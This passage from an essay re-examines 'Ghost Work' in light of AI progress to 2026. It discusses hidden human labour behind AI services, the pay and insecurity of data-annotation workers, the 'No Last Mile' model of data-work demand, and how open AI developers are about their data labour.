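With an elasticity of 0.1, this comes to about nine cents for a task worth a dollar. Requesters don't have to push pay that low, and the $11 average suggests that many didn't. But where they do, a rule that raised the pay to 20 cents would still leave them 80 cents ahead, and so with good reason to keep posting the task. A requester to whom the task was worth only 15 cents would stop. The number of jobs a pay floor destroys therefore depends on how much the tasks are worth to requesters, which these studies don't show for Mechanical Turk.

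In *Monopsony and the Crowd*, a paper dated 2014 but posted four years later, Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2018) had already asked whether requesters on the site held monopsony power. The study shows that Bartlett was wrong to think Gray and Suri had ignored the economics, but it isn't independent of their book because they co-wrote both.

The objection is strongest against benefits that the buyer has to fund and weaker against benefits funded by general taxation. It has little force against a penalty for not paying, since an honest requester would owe no more than before.

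### When companies choose to show the work

In demanding openness, Gray and Suri assume that companies prefer to keep workers out of sight. Gemma Newlands, a sociologist of work, found in *Lifting the curtain* (2021) that this preference depends on the audience. She examined "AI-as-a-service", in which vendors rent out tools such as chatbots or speech recognition over the internet. Vendors regularly hide the people who prepare the data, check the results or impersonate the software.

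In *How artificial is artificial intelligence, really?* (2022), BI Norwegian Business School's summary of her research, she gives the example of contractors who listen to Amazon Echo and Google Home recordings to check how well the software works. Secrecy helps a vendor raise money and avoid awkward questions about privacy.

A vendor can't keep this up when the customer has to help. Suppose a bank rents a chatbot that knows nothing about the bank's accounts. Somebody at the bank will have to sort old enquiries and correct the bot's answers. To explain why, the salesperson who has just praised the AI must admit how limited it is. Newlands calls this a paradox because the vendor needs the hype and the admission at the same time.

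So vendors already reveal some human labour when it suits them, often the customer's own unpaid contribution. They can therefore easily satisfy a simple demand for visibility without helping the workers Gray and Suri had in mind. A vendor could truthfully tell the bank that its chatbot depends on people, meaning the bank's own staff, and never mention the contractors who labelled the data or what it paid them.

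## Has the argument held up as AI has improved?

AI in 2026 does much that Gray and Suri thought would need people for decades, so Gray's 2015 forecast was much too pessimistic about the software. A current model can tell a theme park from a family portrait, work out that posts about "Bey" and "QueenB" belong together, and answer a customer's complaint fluently. By 2025 models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues noted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

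This weakens some parts of the essay more than others. The claim that a particular service needs people can go out of date, because it depends on what software can't do. The complaint that companies hide and underpay the people they do use doesn't depend on the limits of software. The paradox of automation's last mile is partly vulnerable, because it can survive software taking over any given task but holds only if new tasks for people keep appearing.

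### What do people do for AI now?

Katya, a former freelance journalist, went into content marketing for a steadier career and found that AI had already automated much of it. She then got work training AI, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An advert offering at least $45 an hour for copywriting led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. An AI called Melvin interviewed her and asked specific questions about her CV.

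Katya joined a project with several hundred other people. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

AI companies pay for these lists because most work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs and prints the right thing, so a model can practise coding by trial and error. There is no similar check for a financial analysis or an advert, so the companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like. Mercor says about 30,000 of them use its platform each week, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the trade as both lucrative and bleak.

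Justin supplied one example when he labelled a camelback couch. Katya's list of criteria takes more skill to produce, but it can be used to judge any number of answers to the same question.

Lower-paid work continues alongside this. Kirn Gill II, in Missouri, earns $14 an hour from the contractor Telus for comparing two versions of Google's search results and rating which is better. He is one of the workers in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity.

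The same report has an example that fits the paradox well. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, said that since her team began using AI tools, its writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering complaints about errors. The client wants proof that its tool introduced each error, so the writers search old versions of the text, which nobody needed to do before the tool arrived. They also have to correct the tool's mistakes before the client sees them.

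In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who had worked for Meta said that "AI would be the car and humans would be the fuel". If that is right, AI companies will have to keep buying human work for as long as they run their models, but they can eventually stop if the work is needed only to build them.

### "No Last Mile"

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit argument for the fuel view, using a mathematical model with two groups of workers. Most workers produce ordinary goods and services. The rest do "structured human-data work", which includes writing criteria, checking outputs, handling exceptions and updating old tests. Their work adds to a stock of AI capability, which makes the first group more productive.

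The stock also decays. A new version of a model may break the tests that people wrote for the last one, or users may start asking about something new. A shop may change its refund policy, so that yesterday's ideal answer is wrong today. In the model,

next year's capability = (1 − decay rate) × this year's capability + what data workers add

In the long run, people do just enough data work to replace what decays. Workers move between the two groups until both pay the same, and this fixes the share of all labour that goes into data work:

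share = γδ ÷ (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the decay rate and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a future gain is worth than a present one. α is capital's share in production, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%. Suppose capability decays by 16% a year, r is 4%, α is 0.35 and γ is 0.05. The share is then 0.008 ÷ 0.138, or 5.8%, about one worker in 17. The share stays above zero as long as capability decays at all, which is why Ansari and colleagues say there is no last mile.

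Their main estimate is a share of 5 to 7%. To get it, they chose a range for each of the four quantities, drew 200,000 random combinations and averaged the results, which gave 5.85%. They call their ranges conservative. But nobody measured how fast AI capability decays or how many people do this work, so the simulation only shows what the chosen ranges imply. Ansari and colleagues describe the paper as mainly theoretical and suggest testing it with job adverts and records from online platforms.

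The most important assumption is that only people can refill the stock. Data workers' productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so the share would stay at 5.8% even if better tools let each of them do ten times as much. Extra capability is worth less when there is already more of it, and in this model that exactly cancels the gain in output. The model therefore covers AI that helps data workers, but not AI that does their work.

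Suppose software did as much of this work as 3% of the workforce could, at no cost. With the numbers above, the human share would fall from 5.8% to about 3%. If software did as much as a little over 6% of the workforce could, the human share would be zero, even though capability would still decay as fast as before. A changing world will always need maintenance, but people won't necessarily do it.

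Three of the four authors also have a business interest in the answer. The website of micro1, a company in the human-data market, lists Ansari and colleagues as its founder and chief executive, its chief economist, a member of its technical staff and a researcher at Harvard. A month before the paper, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market* that spending on human data might one day pass $1 trillion a year. He asked readers to assume that "self-learning intelligence without human data is impossible at the frontier". The algebra in *No Last Mile* is correct, but it can't support this assumption because it starts from a very similar one.

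### Can software do the data work?

Wan and colleagues tested this more or less by accident while scoring AI developers on how much they tell the public. Six companies hadn't sent in a report, so the researchers searched published documents by hand for evidence on 100 points, which took weeks. They also gave the job to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4.

For each company, the agent missed relevant information that the people had found on an average of eight points, and found information that they had missed on an average of 13. It did worse when the answer was deep in a long technical document and better when the evidence was scattered over many web pages. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and often only an expert could tell the difference.

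Many crowdworkers used to do similar searching and sorting, and the agent found things at least as well as researchers who knew the field. People still had to check its answers, as Gray and Suri would have predicted. But checking a list of findings is usually much less work than compiling it, and Claude 4 is a 2025 model, so newer models may do better.

According to Wan and colleagues, several companies stated in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. Their models may still depend on such labour indirectly, because a company can train its model on text from another company's model, which may have learned from the judgments of paid raters.

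It is harder to know how many data workers have lost their jobs to software. A contractor who rates answers for Google told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about the stress of meeting time targets "in the context of all the layoffs". But contractors also lose work when a client changes its mind or a rival firm wins the contract. Even from the closure of Mechanical Turk, we can't tell how much of its work went to models and how much to other platforms. In the same survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. Katya's experience suggests that both fears are reasonable, but these figures measure what workers expect, not how many have been replaced.

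### Are the workers still hidden and poorly treated?

Katya liked her work and thought it paid well. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday. She was to sign the contract that evening and attend an introductory meeting 45 minutes later, at 6:30. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

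So specialist work can be well paid and still very insecure. The best-known source for a wider picture of the United States is the survey that AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. They got 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents at length. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on 30 September.

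The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid them for time without tasks. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages about $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

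This is much more than the $2 or so that Hara and colleagues measured on Mechanical Turk, but it doesn't show that pay has risen. About four in five respondents were employees of a contractor, and minimum-wage law covers employees. Hara and colleagues also timed the work, while these respondents reported their own wages.

Some of the complaints closely resemble those in *Ghost Work*. A Telus worker said they were paid for five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. A former worker for the platform Outlier had two hours to provoke an AI into misbehaving and earned nothing if the attempt failed. Almost a third of respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. One worker lost access to Outlier for three months, apparently because of an automatic flag, until a friendly manager intervened. Riyaz Khan had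 similar trouble with Amazon ten years earlier.

Poor training also remains a problem. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood instead. A worker with a PhD said her employer had recruited experts in biology and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

The survey can show that these things happen to workers at many companies, since respondents named 28 different contractors, but not how common they are. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would support organisations trying to build "worker power", which probably appealed most to people with a grievance. Some of the percentages also describe very few people. The 73% who believed their real hourly pay had fallen below the minimum wage for some period were 16 of the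 22 respondents who had worked it out. A few of the report's figures are also inconsistent. The share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another.

For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) did eight months of fieldwork in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh, watching nearly 60 hours of training classes and interviewing 34 people. Many saw online work as a prestigious technical career. They rented computers in internet cafés, copied the adverts of successful freelancers and followed YouTube lessons in languages they barely knew. Some posed as Americans, using borrowed identity papers and software that disguised their location. Others hid their phone numbers inside pictures so that clients could contact them directly and avoid the platform's fees.

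Being hidden also lost them future work. Clients made them sign confidentiality agreements, banned them from showing finished jobs in a portfolio and sometimes threatened to sue if they claimed credit. An American worker in the AWU-CWA survey also complained that confidentiality agreements hurt people's résumés. Facebook had asked the same of its news curators in 2016. For a freelancer who gets each job on the strength of the last one, being able to claim credit may matter more than whether the end customer knows she exists.

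Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how people cope, and a questionnaire would probably have missed the phone numbers in the pictures. But only 15 of the 34 participants did data annotation, and 28 were men. Many were web developers or graphic designers, so their accounts of unfair clients aren't necessarily about AI work. Rahman and Sultana found many of the participants through training centres and required at least six months' experience, which leaves out people who tried the work and quickly gave up.

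Neither study can show whether conditions have improved since 2017. In *Digital Labor*, the same two researchers also reviewed 143 earlier papers covering 2015 to 2024 (Rahman and Sultana, 2025). The papers repeatedly describe low pay, unpaid waiting and sudden suspensions. Researchers had proposed regular audits and independent reviews of platforms, but hardly anyone had put them into practice.

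Long chains of contractors make the workers harder to see. The Dutch research group SOMO linked Google and Microsoft each to 15 suppliers of data work. Of the 30 suppliers it studied, 20 had their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour came from poorer countries.

### Have companies become more open?

Some services still look more automatic than they are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity point to Amazon's checkout-free shops, where hundreds of workers in India helped the payment process run smoothly, and to "autonomous" vehicles that technicians guide remotely. They call this "fauxtomation", which is as imprecise a term as "pseudo-AI".

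Wan and colleagues score 13 developers on 100 questions in their transparency index, the nearest thing to a measurement of openness about data labour. One question covers almost exactly what Gray and Suri wanted companies to disclose: how much the people who produce data earn, where they are and what protections they have. IBM passed that question. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI failed it, along with the other 11 questions about how they acquire data. OpenAI passed only one of the 12, and the average score on them was 31%.

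A developer can generally get a point without revealing what anyone earns, either by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming the supplier that does, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. The research centre behind the index also has partnerships with IBM and Google, though Wan and colleagues say these didn't affect the scores.

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. Companies' willingness to cooperate is a better sign. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, against 30% a year later. The researchers approached more companies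 the second time, which explains some of the drop. Still, of the nine companies they scored in both years, all wrote a report in 2024 but only seven did in 2025.

Gray and Suri hoped that consumers would put pressure on companies. So far, business customers seem to get more information than consumers do. On questions about data, computing power and other resources, developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business takes on some of the risk when it builds a product on someone else's model, so it asks where the data came from. That fits what Newlands found about vendors. But a business has less reason to ask about wages than about the source of the data.

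Law may do more than customers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on, and penalties for breaking its rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026. But the summary covers the data, not the people who produced it, so a developer could presumably describe Katya's questions and answers in full without mentioning that her job lasted two days.
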